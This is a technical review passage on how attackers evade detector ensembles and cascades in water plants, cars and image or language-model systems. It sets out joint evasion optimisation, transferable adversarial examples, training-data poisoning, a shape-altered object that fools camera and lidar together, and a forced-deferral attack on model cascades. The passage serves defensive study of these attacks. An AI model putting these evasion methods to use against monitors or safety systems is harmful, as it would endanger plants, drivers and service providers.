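The number of detectors an attacker has to fool depends on the rule that combines their outputs. Under an "any" rule, where one detector is enough to raise the alarm, the attacker must fool all of them. Under a k-of-n rule, the attacker must fool n − k + 1, which is two for a two-of-three vote. Under an "all" rule, fooling one is enough. The majority vote that did so well on false alarms is therefore easier to evade than the "any" rule.

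An attacker could also exploit negative weights. In the ensemble that Wolsing and colleagues optimised on SWaT, an alarm from MinMax was just enough to alert the operator, but an alarm from PASAD had a weight of −0.91. An attacker who deliberately set off PASAD could therefore cancel MinMax's alarm, unless other detectors made up the difference.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let x be the readings that the detectors receive during an attack, and δ the changes that the attacker makes to them. Detector i turns the readings into a score sᵢ and raises an alarm if the score reaches its threshold τᵢ. Under the "any" rule, the attacker needs a δ that meets these conditions:

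- δ is zero for every signal that the attacker does not control.
- The physical effect, such as an overflowing tank, still happens.
- sᵢ(x + δ) < τᵢ for every detector i.

*FEVA-ICS*, a 2026 framework by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues for testing industrial detectors, adds conditions that keep the false readings believable. Each value must stay within the sensor's valid range, and the changes must not jump from one time step to the next.

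The condition on the scores looks like a separate problem for each detector, but the attacker can merge them into one:

M(δ) = the largest of sᵢ(x + δ) − τᵢ over all detectors i

M, the largest difference between any detector's score and its threshold, is negative exactly when no detector raises an alarm. A search method that can lower one detector's score can usually lower M too. At each step it lowers the score of whichever detector is furthest above its threshold, and it stops when every score is below its threshold. If the ensemble raises an alarm only when at least k of its n detectors do, the attacker uses the k-th largest difference instead of the largest. If the detectors are neural networks and the attacker knows their parameters, the attacker can use calculus to find which small change to the readings lowers a detector's score fastest.

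The search may still fail, because there may be no δ that evades every detector. Evading an "any" ensemble takes at least as much effort as evading its hardest member. It takes no more effort if whatever evades that member also evades the others. It takes much more only if the inputs that evade one detector tend to set off another.

Adding the simple test to the running sum under the "any" rule makes the tank from the first section only a little harder to attack. The running sum let the attacker's error grow by 0.3 mm a second, while the simple test allowed residuals of up to 1 mm. The simple test prevents a sudden jump of 5 mm at the start, but the attacker can reach the same error in about seven seconds by keeping the residuals just under 1 mm.

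If adversarial examples transfer between models, the attacker can craft them against a single model instead of searching for inputs that fool the whole ensemble. That model may be a substitute the attacker built.

### Ensembles in image recognition

Researchers first tested these ideas thoroughly on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They compared how much distortion, the overall size of the change to the image, an attacker needed with and without the ensemble.

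In one experiment, they combined three detectors of adversarial examples under the "any" rule and attacked the largest score, as described above. Fooling the unprotected classifier required an average distortion of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors required 0.18, about 60% more but still invisible to a viewer.

He et al. then built adversarial examples against each of the three detectors separately and tried them on the other two. Two of the detectors were classifiers, one trained on the images and the other on the network's inner layers. The third estimated how unusual the activity in the last hidden layer was.

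| Examples built against | Fooled the image classifier | Fooled the inner-layer classifier | Fooled the density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density estimate | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density estimate added little, since nearly every input that fooled either of the other detectors fooled it too. He et al. suggest that the ensemble was weak because attacks transfer between detectors. That can only be part of the explanation, because the other two detectors disagreed about half the time and the joint attack still needed only 0.18. Even when attacks on one model often fail against another, some inputs may fool both, and an attacker who searches for one directly may find it close to the original input.

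Another of their targets compared a classifier's outputs on an image and on two simplified versions of it, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. Fooling this defence took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone on handwritten digits, but 36% less on small colour photographs. A better search probably explains the second figure. All these numbers are upper limits, because each is the smallest distortion that somebody found and someone else may find a smaller one.

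By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 of these defences, all published at leading machine-learning conferences, and substantially weakened every one. Three were ensembles. In the results below, accuracy is the share of attacked images that the ensemble still classified correctly.

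The first ensemble gave each network a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, so that the networks' combined answers formed an error-correcting code. Its designers reported 57% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to under 5%. The ensemble had looked strong because a chain of numerically unstable calculations made the search directions useless. Tramèr and colleagues removed those calculations from the version of the ensemble they used for the search.

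The second included a training term that rewarded its members for disagreeing about the less likely classes, which is close to a direct attempt to make step 2 of the argument true. Its reported accuracy was 48%, but the original test had stopped several of its attacks after only ten steps. Using larger steps lowered accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 of these larger steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different search method reduced it to zero.

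The third took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three outputs. This attack is a poor match for a majority vote, where fooling two members is enough, but it still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

They conclude only that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can call it robust, not that diversity is worthless. They also argue that such tests cannot be automated, because each defence fails in its own way. The results may not carry over fully to industrial plants. An attacker on an image classifier can usually change every pixel, while an attacker in a plant may control only a few sensors, whose readings have to agree with all the others.

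### Concealment in a water network

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who disturbs a water distribution system and also intercepts and falsifies some of the readings on their way to the control room, where the detector runs. The false readings only have to hide the disturbance, so making them more convincing does not weaken the physical attack.

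The main detector was an autoencoder that averaged its reconstruction error over all sensors. A white-box attacker finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats this until the average falls below the threshold. On WADI, changing the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The averaging probably helped the attacker, since reducing the few largest errors can lower the average over all 82 sensors.

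Under the same limits, an attacker who replayed old readings on fewer than 95% of the signals caused more alarms, because the old values contradicted the live ones. This supports the version of the argument for diversity in which protection comes from signals the attacker cannot change.

Erba and colleagues also built a black-box attack. The attacker eavesdrops on normal traffic, trains an autoencoder on it, and uses that model to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones within milliseconds. The same method worked against three kinds of neural network, although the attacker never queries the detector. This is to be expected because detectors trained on normal operation all learn some description of the same plant's normal behavior. An attacker who can imitate that behavior well does not need to know which detectors are in use.

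### Transfer between industrial detectors

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (2025), by Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues at the University of Málaga, tested whether adversarial examples built against one model also evade other detectors trained with labelled anomalies. The attacker had the training data but no knowledge of the detector. The attacker trained a small neural network as a substitute, used four methods to build adversarial examples against it, and tried them on six detectors. Two were neural networks, and the other four were random forests or boosted trees, which are themselves ensembles of decision trees.

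The table gives detection rates on records from electric-vehicle charging stations under one of the stronger attack methods. The attacker could change continuous values, such as the energy consumed, by up to the amount shown at the top of each column.

| Detector | No attack | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 92.1% | 83.6% | 75.4% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
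| Random forest | 91.0% | 83.3% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 49.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 92.7% | 89.0% | 84.4% | 79.0% | 61.8% |

The tree ensembles' performance fell more than the single neural network's, even though the attacker's substitute model was also a neural network. The tree-based detectors again declined more sharply on the other data set, which came from sensors in a simulated clean room. Voting among many trees trained on the same data evidently gave little protection.

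The attacks were not very efficient, though. A change of 0.11 made the random forest miss only about eight more anomalies in every hundred, and in work on images, changes above 0.3 usually count as visible. The anomalies in the charging data were also artificial, made by randomly altering normal records, so the test gives little evidence about whether an attacker could sustain a physical effect.

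Ghosh and colleagues obtained much more dramatic results in 2026 with 14 detectors on SWaT and BATADAL. Their black-box attacker can submit trial readings to the detector. The attacker tries each sensor in turn, shifting its reading by 1% of its range and moving correlated sensors with it, to find the shift that causes the most errors. The attack does not change on/off actuators. It aims both to hide attacks and to cause false alarms during normal operation.

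Recall fell to zero, or within 0.01% of it, for ten of the 14. One of the ten was a random forest on SWaT, which had previously detected 97.8% of the attacked data. The recall of a single decision tree also fell to zero, from 93.4%, so voting among trees gave the forest no advantage against this attack.

Ghosh and colleagues report that two detectors kept some robustness, a support vector machine and a neural network that smooths its inputs with a filter. The support vector machine had a recall of 100%, but its accuracy was 12.14%, the same as the share of SWaT data under attack. It had therefore flagged every point as an attack, so its recall is little evidence of robustness. The neural network still detected 98.5% of attacked points, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 37% of normal ones.

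Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether examples built to fool one detector would fool another, using four pairs of detectors. In three pairs, the examples fooled the second detector 74%, 90% and 96% of the time. In the fourth, only 12% of the examples built against a decision tree that reads short windows of time fooled a convolutional network that reads single time points. The researchers take this as evidence that detectors with different time windows resist transfer, and suggest such diversity as a defence.

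The exact figure in that fourth test was 0.1214, which again matches the share of SWaT data under attack. A network that no longer raised any alarms would have exactly this error rate, because it would miss every attack and classify all the normal data correctly. If this is what happened, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have succeeded completely in the test that looks best for diversity.

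The attacker may also be unable to make all these trial submissions. Erba and colleagues rule them out because a failed attempt in a working plant could raise the alarm, although an attacker with a private copy of the detector would not have this problem. Ghosh and colleagues attacked their detectors one at a time and defeated each with a shift chosen for it. It remains unknown whether a single shift would have defeated a vote among several different types of detector.

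### When all the members learn from the same data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not need to disguise the attack later. If a recording of normal operation contains an attack, a range check stores a wider range, a nearest-neighbour detector stores the attack as an example of normal behaviour, and an autoencoder learns to reconstruct it. All three may then accept the same attack. Contamination can thus create a shared blind spot, like the 15% of attacks that every detector missed in the earlier example, and the attacker can choose which attacks it covers.

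*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measured how much contaminated training data harmed 11 detectors on SWaT. The researchers added randomly chosen attack readings labelled as normal, added the attack readings closest to the average normal state, or added noise to normal readings. The amount ranged from 1% to 10% of the original data. The table gives each detector's F1 with clean data and its largest drop in F1 across the 12 conditions.

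| Detector | Basis of its score | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a 30-step sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density compared with that around nearby points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one time point | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
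| One-class SVM | Boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Reconstruction from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | A separate histogram for each sensor | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a point with random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Adding random attack readings did the most harm, and 1% was often enough (about 2,800 attack readings among 277,000 normal ones). The F1 score of the LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.881 to 0.440, that of LOF from 0.876 to 0.398, and that of ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305. These three detectors scored highest on clean data, so an operator who chose ensemble members by test score would have picked all of them. The study did not test an ensemble, but a vote would probably detect attacks poorly once most of its members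 had lost half their F1 or more.

The detectors whose performance fell most compare each new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few stored attacks are enough to make similar ones look normal. PCA, histograms and isolation forests summarise the whole data set, and a small amount of contamination barely changes that summary. Mixing the two kinds would protect an ensemble better than mixing several neighbour-based methods, but the ensemble would perform somewhat worse on clean data. Adding noise to normal readings did little harm to any of the 11 detectors, although the researchers tried only one fairly low noise level.

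Some of the harm may come from how they divided the data. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they split individual time points at random between training and testing, so the contaminated training data could contain a reading from one second of an attack and the test data the reading from the next. This is a fair model of an attacker who plants readings from the same attack that will follow, but accidental contamination with an unrelated attack should do less damage.

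The test was lenient in that the researchers set every threshold using clean, labelled data. Few plants have such data, and the same contamination could easily reach the data an operator uses for tuning. Training each ensemble member on recordings from a different period or a separately protected archive would at least make the attacker tamper with more than one source.

### One object that deceives a camera and a lidar

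Self-driving cars are a hard target because their detectors use different physical signals. A camera records colour and brightness, while a lidar measures reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Many cars fuse the two, on the assumption that an attacker cannot deceive both at once and that the unaffected sensor will correct the other.

Earlier attacks seemed to support this. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly its shape, so it may fool the camera but not the lidar. Researchers had fooled lidar systems with lasers, but nobody had shown that the same lasers fool a camera-based detector. An attacker could combine the two methods, but would have to keep them precisely synchronised.

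Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, chose to alter an object's shape because this affects both sensors, moving the lidar points and changing the shading in the camera image. They started from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated what each sensor would record. An optimisation program then adjusted the surface until the fused system no longer detected the object. This is the same kind of joint search as before, but the attacker changes a physical object instead of the sensor readings.

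When the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion system, the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes. Objects built to fool one fusion system also fooled others about 75% of the time on average. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The physical evidence is more limited. A printed object escaped detection by a real car-mounted lidar in 107 of 108 frames. But the researchers tested both sensors together only in a miniature setting, not on a full-sized car driving towards the object. In the miniature tests, the object went undetected at 85–90% of 20 positions.

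One object can deceive the models behind both sensors if a single physical property affects both measurements and the attacker can predict how, either from knowledge of the system or through transfer. The attacker doesn't have to falsify any data, because both sensors measure the object correctly and both models still fail to recognise it. Encrypting the signals would therefore not help, and neither would checking that the sensors agree, since they do.

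In a later review, also titled *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) cover 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, only a few of which deal with fusion. They describe objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together, and false lidar points placed to stay consistent with the camera image. They also simulated a combined infrared-laser and lidar attack that made the car detect a nonexistent obstacle. They argue that the fusion rule is now a target, and found no defences that account for consistency between sensors. Such defences should help against attacks that disturb one sensor, but probably less against an object like the altered cone.

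### What defenders can change

One response is to use many more models. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes a large ensemble of image classifiers, each trained on images transformed in a different way, because it found that different transformations stop different attacks and that two or three rarely stop them all. But this finding does not show that the ensemble would resist an attack optimised against all its models together, and such attacks defeated the ensembles tested by He, Tramèr and their colleagues.

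Some industrial ensembles have done better. Meskini and colleagues cite an electricity-theft detector that withstood white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, and an ensemble of four model types that detected 98–99% of adversarial inputs. Its developers had trained the second ensemble on adversarial examples and tested it on only two types of attack, so it is hard to tell how much combining models helped. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists such training, which a later section covers, among the few defences that have kept any advantage against adaptive attackers.

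Defenders can also add signals that are harder to falsify. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, simulated a water plant that records the voltage and current of its pumps as well as flows and levels. If a pump reports "off" while drawing current, the mismatch reveals the false report. They still found that an attacker who can manipulate the recorded data could evade their models, so the extra signals help only if they reach the detector by a route the attacker does not control.

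The evidence for this kind of separation is fairly good, though indirect. Erba and colleagues found that their attacks weakened as the attacker controlled fewer signals, and that replay failed when even a few signals were out of reach. They note that fully authenticated sensor readings would eventually prevent such attacks. This would be expensive, because many plants run decades-old equipment that does not support authentication.

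Nobody can use the training data to contaminate checks based on physical laws or on the plant's design, but these checks can still miss attacks. Moradpoor and colleagues describe an earlier study on SWaT in which nine such checks raised no false alarms under adversarial attacks but also failed to detect the attacks.

The running sum on the tank showed that a defence can limit the damage even if the attacker always evades it. An ensemble could do the same by leaving the attacker only weak or slow attacks. Most of the studies above count missed alarms but do not measure how much physical damage the attacker had to give up to avoid detection. When the false readings go only to the detector, as in the attacks by Erba and colleagues, evasion may not reduce the damage at all. When the same readings also control the valve, any limit on how far the attacker can falsify them also limits the damage.

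## Running models in sequence to filter and escalate alarms

In a cascade, each model filters the cases that reach the next one. Unlike a member of an ensemble, a later model never receives the cases an earlier one discards.

Designers usually accept this loss to save computation. A car's internal network can carry thousands of messages a second, too many for a large model to check, but the large model may well be able to check the few percent that a small model flags as suspicious.

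### Screening, naming and responding

Some cascades use a small model to screen data for a larger one. *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect jamming, in which an attacker's radio signal disrupts the Wi-Fi links of factory sensors. A neural network with 1,362 parameters runs on each sensor's microcontroller. It sends suspicious windows of data to a group of models with about 2.8 million parameters, which run on a graphics processor in the control room.

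Other cascades first detect an attack and then classify it. *FAST-IDS* (Devika S, Hari and colleagues, 2025) analyses the position and speed messages that connected cars broadcast to each other. Its first model flags abnormal messages, and its second assigns each one to one of 19 types of attack. The second model need not discard anything, but unless it has a class for normal data, it will label every false alarm as an attack.

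In a third kind of cascade, the last stage responds automatically, for instance by taking control of the pumps. A false alarm then changes how the plant runs, as well as wasting an operator's time.

*VPID* (2026), designed for office networks, uses a decision tree to discard obviously normal traffic and a text classifier to identify the likely attack. It then compares the resulting risk score with two thresholds to choose one of three levels of response.

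### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the first detector escalates suspicious windows and the second makes the final decision. Let d₁ be the share of attack windows that the first detector escalates, and d₂ the share of those escalated attack windows that the second one flags. Let f₁ and f₂ be the same shares for normal windows. An alarm requires both detectors, so

detection rate = d₁ × d₂

false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

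If the detectors cost c₁ and c₂ per window, and e is the share of all windows that the first one escalates, then

mean cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose the first detector escalates 95% of attack windows and 5% of normal ones, and the second flags 90% of the attack windows and 2% of the normal windows it receives. The cascade detects 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of attack windows, with a false alarm rate of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. If the first detector uses 1 unit of compute per window and the second uses 100, the cascade uses about 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per window on average, because nearly all windows are normal, compared with 100 if the second detector ran on every window.

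With one window in 10,000 under attack, a million windows would go through the cascade like this:

| | Under attack | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the first detector | 100 | 999,900 |
| Escalated to the second | 95 | 49,995 |
| Final alarms | 85.5 | 1,000 |

About 8% of the final alarms are real, compared with 0.2% of the windows that the first detector escalates.

Since d₂ cannot exceed 100%, the detection rate cannot exceed d₁. Even with a perfect second detector, this cascade would detect only 95% of attack windows, and a third or fourth stage could lower that rate but not raise it. To raise the limit, the designer has to make the first detector escalate more windows. If a looser threshold escalated 99% of attack windows and 20% of normal ones, the limit would rise to 99% and the mean computation to about 21 units.

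The cascade gives the same results as an ensemble of the two detectors under the "all" rule, but it skips the second detector when the first raises no alarm.

The formulas hold only if d₂ and f₂ are measured on cases that the first detector escalated. If the same 90% and 2% came from testing the second detector on all windows, the cascade's detection rate could be anywhere from 85% to 90%, depending on how much the two detectors' misses overlap. Its false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. It would be 2% if the first detector also raised an alarm on every window where the second raised a false one, because screening would then remove none of the second detector's false alarms.

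Bouferroum and colleagues faced this problem because one of their second-stage models had learned from all normal windows but in use would receive only the odd ones, mostly windows in which movement had disturbed the radio signal. They expected this to cause extra false alarms, so they retrained the model on normal windows that the first stage had escalated. In the final system, the first stage escalated 8.6% of normal windows and the full chain raised false alarms on 0.4% of them, so the second stage wrongly flagged about one in 21 of the normal windows it received.

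The first stage used 6.5 millijoules per window and the full chain used 95.9, both measured on the same graphics processor. With 8.6% of windows escalated, the average is about 14 millijoules per window, roughly a sixth of what the second stage would use if it examined every window. Even a 0.4% false alarm rate means an average of one false alarm a minute per sensor, because each sensor produces four overlapping windows a second, though the false alarms would tend to come in bursts.

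### Where the first stage sets the limit

Screening barely reduced detection in CITADEL. When Bouferroum and colleagues sent every window straight to the second stage, the detection rate for unfamiliar attacks changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The exception was a jammer that transmitted in short, irregular bursts. The first stage failed to escalate 2.5% of its windows and the full chain missed 5%, so half of the missed windows never reached the later models, which might have recognised them.

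The limit matters much more in FAST-IDS. Devika S and colleagues report a first-stage recall of 92.79%, but this averages the recall on normal data (99.67%) and on attacks (85.9%). The first stage therefore misses about 14% of attack data, which the second stage cannot recover.

The second stage has a reported accuracy of 97.88% but an average recall of 78.81%. The accuracy appears to be averaged over separate yes-or-no decisions for each class, where most of the correct answers are an easy "no", so recall better reflects how often the system names an attack correctly. Multiplying the two stages' recall (0.859 × 0.788) shows that the chain detects and correctly names about 68% of attack data. It detects another 18% but misnames it, which could lead to the wrong response.

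A first stage can also settle cases in both directions. In *AMDS* (2026), which protects ordinary computer networks, the first stage is itself an ensemble. If its combined confidence exceeds 0.85 and its members disagree little, its verdict is final, whether that verdict is "attack" or "normal". Only the remaining cases go on to slower checks. The detection rate becomes

a + u × d₂

where a is the share of attacks that the first stage flags at once and u is the share it escalates. The limit is now a + u, and the attacks beyond it are those that the first stage confidently calls normal.

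### CANMentor: a small model in the car, a large one in the cloud

Liu, Gao and colleagues built a cascade of this kind for cars (*CANMentor*, 2026). A model smaller than one megabyte reads the car's CAN network in windows of 64 messages and assigns a probability to normal traffic and to each known type of attack. If the highest probability is at least 0.90, the car normally acts on the small model's classification alone. If it is lower, the car sends the window to a large language model in the cloud, which the researchers adapted to read CAN messages as numbers instead of text.

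The car also escalates a random 0.5% of the windows about which the small model is confident. A model trained on few examples of a type of attack may misclassify it with high confidence, and a confidence threshold alone would miss these errors. The random sample is too small, however, to correct many of them as they happen.

To protect the driver's privacy, the car uploads an altered copy of each window. A generator network flips 35% or 40% of the bits, depending on the data set, and is meant to preserve the features that matter for classification. The cloud model returns a score for each class. If the scores arrive within a set time, the car replaces its own classification with the highest-scoring class. Otherwise, it keeps its own. In either case, the car stores the scores and periodically retrains the small model to reproduce them, a method called distillation.

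Liu and colleagues tested three cloud models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on recordings from real vehicles. On windows below the 0.90 threshold, the small models were right 54.6% to 57.6% of the time, while the cloud models were right 95.7% to 97.0% of the time despite the flipped bits, with little difference between the three sizes.

Distillation also helped individual cars detect attacks they had mostly missed. The researchers had divided the training data among five simulated cars so that each had a different mix of attacks. One car had only two training windows of an attack that falsifies the engine's coolant temperature, and it detected 0.6% of such windows. After distillation it detected 73% to 90%, depending on the cloud model. Another car's detection of flooding attacks rose from 12.6% to at least 98%. Distillation thus raises the limit that the first stage places on detection,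 but only for attacks that come after the retraining.

All these results come from kinds of traffic that the cloud models had trained on. In a harder test, the researchers trained the smallest cloud model on one vehicle data set and tested it on the other, using only normal traffic and one type of attack found in both. Its accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. A car with unfamiliar traffic might therefore escalate a window and get back an answer little better than its own.

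The researchers also did not test the system over a mobile network. Checking a window, altering it and running the cloud model took 31 to 38 milliseconds in total, excluding communication, which may take longer than everything else. If replies usually arrived too late, the cloud model would help only through retraining.

### i-SDT: from prediction to control

*Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) describes i-SDT, a chain that ends in an automatic response. Its first stage is a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its sensor readings. The twin is a neural network trained on normal operation, with added penalties for predictions that break physical laws. One applies if inflow minus outflow doesn't match the change in a tank's level, and another if the pressure drop along a pipe doesn't fit the flow. The twin makes each prediction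 50 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

The second stage classifies the residuals from the last 50 seconds as normal operation, an attack on one part of the plant's control network, or a coordinated attack on several parts. If it predicts either type of attack with a confidence above 0.80, the third stage takes over the pumps and valves.

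The third stage uses model predictive control. It tries out possible commands on the twin for the next 15 seconds, selects the sequence that keeps the plant closest to safe settings, carries out the first command and repeats the calculation. It also keeps the predicted readings inside the safety limits by a margin that grows with the twin's uncertainty and the estimated risk of an attack. Normal control resumes only after 60 normal verdicts in a row and a further 30 seconds in which the twin's predictions match the plant.

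On recorded attacks, i-SDT gave these results:

| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.894 | 0.866 |
| False alarm rate | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Mean time to detection | 43.7 s | 51.4 s |

On SWaT, i-SDT's false alarm rate is 44.1% lower than the 5.9% of TranAD, the best competing detector. This comparison uses real plant recordings, but it favours i-SDT. TranAD was trained only to model normal data, and the researchers added a simple classifier to it without retraining the rest, whereas i-SDT's second stage was trained to separate the three classes. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge this advantage.

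A false alarm rate of 3.3% is also high for a system that takes over control of a plant. At one decision a second, it means about 48 minutes of false alarms a day. The automatic controller would be in charge for even longer, because normal control takes at least 90 seconds to return. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.90 lowers the rate to 1.1%, or about 16 minutes a day, but F1 falls to 0.874 and the mean time to detection rises by 12.5 seconds.

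The control results come from simulation, because recorded data cannot show how a plant would respond to new commands. The researchers wrote a separate simulator from hydraulic equations so that the controller would not be tested on its own model. On the simulated SWaT plant, i-SDT cut the cost of disruption by 56.3% compared with shutting down the whole plant after each attack. A competing controller cut it by 38.6%, so a large part of the reduction comes from avoiding shutdowns. The simulated plant returned to a safe, steady state in 267 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour after a shutdown.

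In 51 simulated attacks, i-SDT never exceeded a safety limit by more than 10%. The researchers calculate that the true rate of such violations could still be as high as 6.9%. They tested only falsified sensor readings, not attacks that take over a PLC or an actuator.

An error early in the chain affects the stages after it. In an experiment without the mass-balance penalty, the false alarm rate on SWaT doubled to 6.7%, detection time rose from 43.7 to 62.3 seconds, and the cost of disruption increased by 17%, although the controller was the same. Such errors can also be deliberate, since an attacker may try to manipulate what the chain escalates or how it responds.

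### Acting before the tank overflows

A correct verdict is useless if the tank has already overflowed. Delays along a cascade add up, so the designer needs

time to detect + time to escalate + time to respond < time until damage

In the tank from the first section, if false readings keep the valve open when the water reaches the high mark, the tank overflows 300 seconds later. A mean detection time of 44 seconds, like i-SDT's on SWaT, leaves plenty of time to respond. If the tank filled five times as fast, it would overflow after 60 seconds. The mean would still fall within that limit, but a detection as slow as i-SDT's slowest on SWaT, 127 seconds, would come more than a minute too late.

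The average detection time is therefore the wrong figure to design for. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) treats the time to detection as a random variable, because a detector needs a varying amount of data before it can decide. A designer can then consider how often detection would miss the deadline as well as how long it usually takes.

Faster computers would do little to shorten the delays in i-SDT and CITADEL. One full cycle of i-SDT takes 69 milliseconds on a workstation, so nearly all of its 44-second delay comes from waiting for enough evidence. CITADEL takes 14 milliseconds to analyse a window that takes eight seconds to record. In CANMentor, by contrast, the delay depends largely on the network connection.

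Another way to gain time is to raise the alarm earlier. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) places the alarm boundary inside the plant's safe range, because if the detector waits until the plant reaches the edge, any delay in responding will carry it over. For a tank whose level rises 1 mm a second and a total delay of 60 seconds, the boundary has to be at least 6 cm below the rim. This margin reduces the plant's operating range and makes normal fluctuations more likely to cross the boundary.

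*RISK* (2026) uses the deadline to classify recorded or simulated attacks. It compares when the attack is detected, when recovery finishes and when the plant breaks its safety limits. Recovery is "infeasible" if it never finishes or if, before it finishes, the plant breaks a limit that recovery was supposed to protect. It is "unsafe" if the recovery itself breaks some other limit, as might happen if closing one valve raised the pressure elsewhere. Otherwise the attack is "recoverable". The published procedure counts violations of the protected limits only from detection onward, so a tank that overflowed before the alarm would need a separate check.

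Some attacks leave no residual to detect. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022), in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who controls every command and sensor reading and can cancel all traces of the attack. They calculate a conservative limit on how long a plant can remain under such an attack and still be safe with a chosen probability. The defender must restore trusted control within that time, whether or not there has been an alarm, for example by reloading a clean copy of the control software at regular intervals.

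When an alarm occurs, the first stage can act while the second analyses the case. In CANMentor, a simple example, the car produces its own verdict within a millisecond and replaces it only if a better one arrives in time. In the tank, the first alarm could close the inlet valve for two minutes while a slower model checks the readings. A false alarm would then interrupt the supply briefly instead of shutting down the plant, provided the tank holds enough water for those two minutes.

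## Attacks on a chain of models

A cascade gives an attacker several places to interfere. Suppose two detectors monitor a water tank, and the second examines only the readings that the first flags. The attacker could make false readings look normal enough for the first detector to discard them, or make so many harmless readings look suspicious that they overload the second detector and it misses the real attack. If one stage estimates the water level and the next relies on that estimate, an error in the first carries into the second. If an alarm closes the inlet valve automatically, the attacker can cut off the water by setting off the alarm.

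Most evidence on forced escalation comes from chains of language models that answer questions. The two main studies, both from 2026, did not involve industrial plants.

### Slipping past the first model

An attacker who fools the first model does not have to fool the second, which never receives the case. CITADEL, a jamming detector by Bouferroum and colleagues, raises an alarm only if both of its stages find an attack, so fooling either one is enough, as with an "all" vote. Bouferroum and colleagues nevertheless say that an attacker must evade both stages at once, and they found that changes which help fool one stage do little to fool the other.

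In tests by Bouferroum and colleagues, Magmaw, a published program that learns to disguise attack signals, got up to 57.9% of the windows from one kind of jammer through the whole chain. Most of them evaded the first stage. The second stage, tested alone on familiar kinds of jamming, missed fewer than 5%. Bouferroum and colleagues call a bypass of the first stage "a computational shortcut, not a security breach", arguing that jamming strong enough to disrupt the link should also be strong enough to detect. That may be true, but none of their six metrics measures whether the link still worked during the windows that got through.

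The study probably also understates what a well-informed attacker could do. When the researchers attacked the first stage with full knowledge of its parameters, fewer than 0.7% of windows got past it on average. Magmaw, without that knowledge, did far better under the same limit on the size of the changes, so the better-informed attack cannot have been close to the best available.

### Making every question look hard

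*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2026) presents an attack on cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. A small model answers first, and the system passes the question to a large model if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. The attacker is a user who wants the large model's answers at the provider's expense. They can study the small model or a similar one in advance, but do not know how the system measures confidence or what the threshold is.

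The attack shrinks the image slightly, without otherwise changing it, and adds a patterned border around it. The attacker optimises the border to make the small model spread its probability over more possible answers, which lowers every common measure of confidence. The same border works on new images, so the attacker has to compute it only once.

In most tests, the cascade sent nearly every question to the large model, even at a threshold that would normally escalate only 10%. On one set of exam questions, the small model's average probability for its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. Accuracy rose because the large model answered almost everything. With one pair of models and a normal escalation rate of 10%, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 89.7% on one benchmark and from 40.2% to 55.1% on another. Liu and colleagues give no cost figures, but a cascade that escalates everything costs more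 than the large model alone because it also runs the small model.

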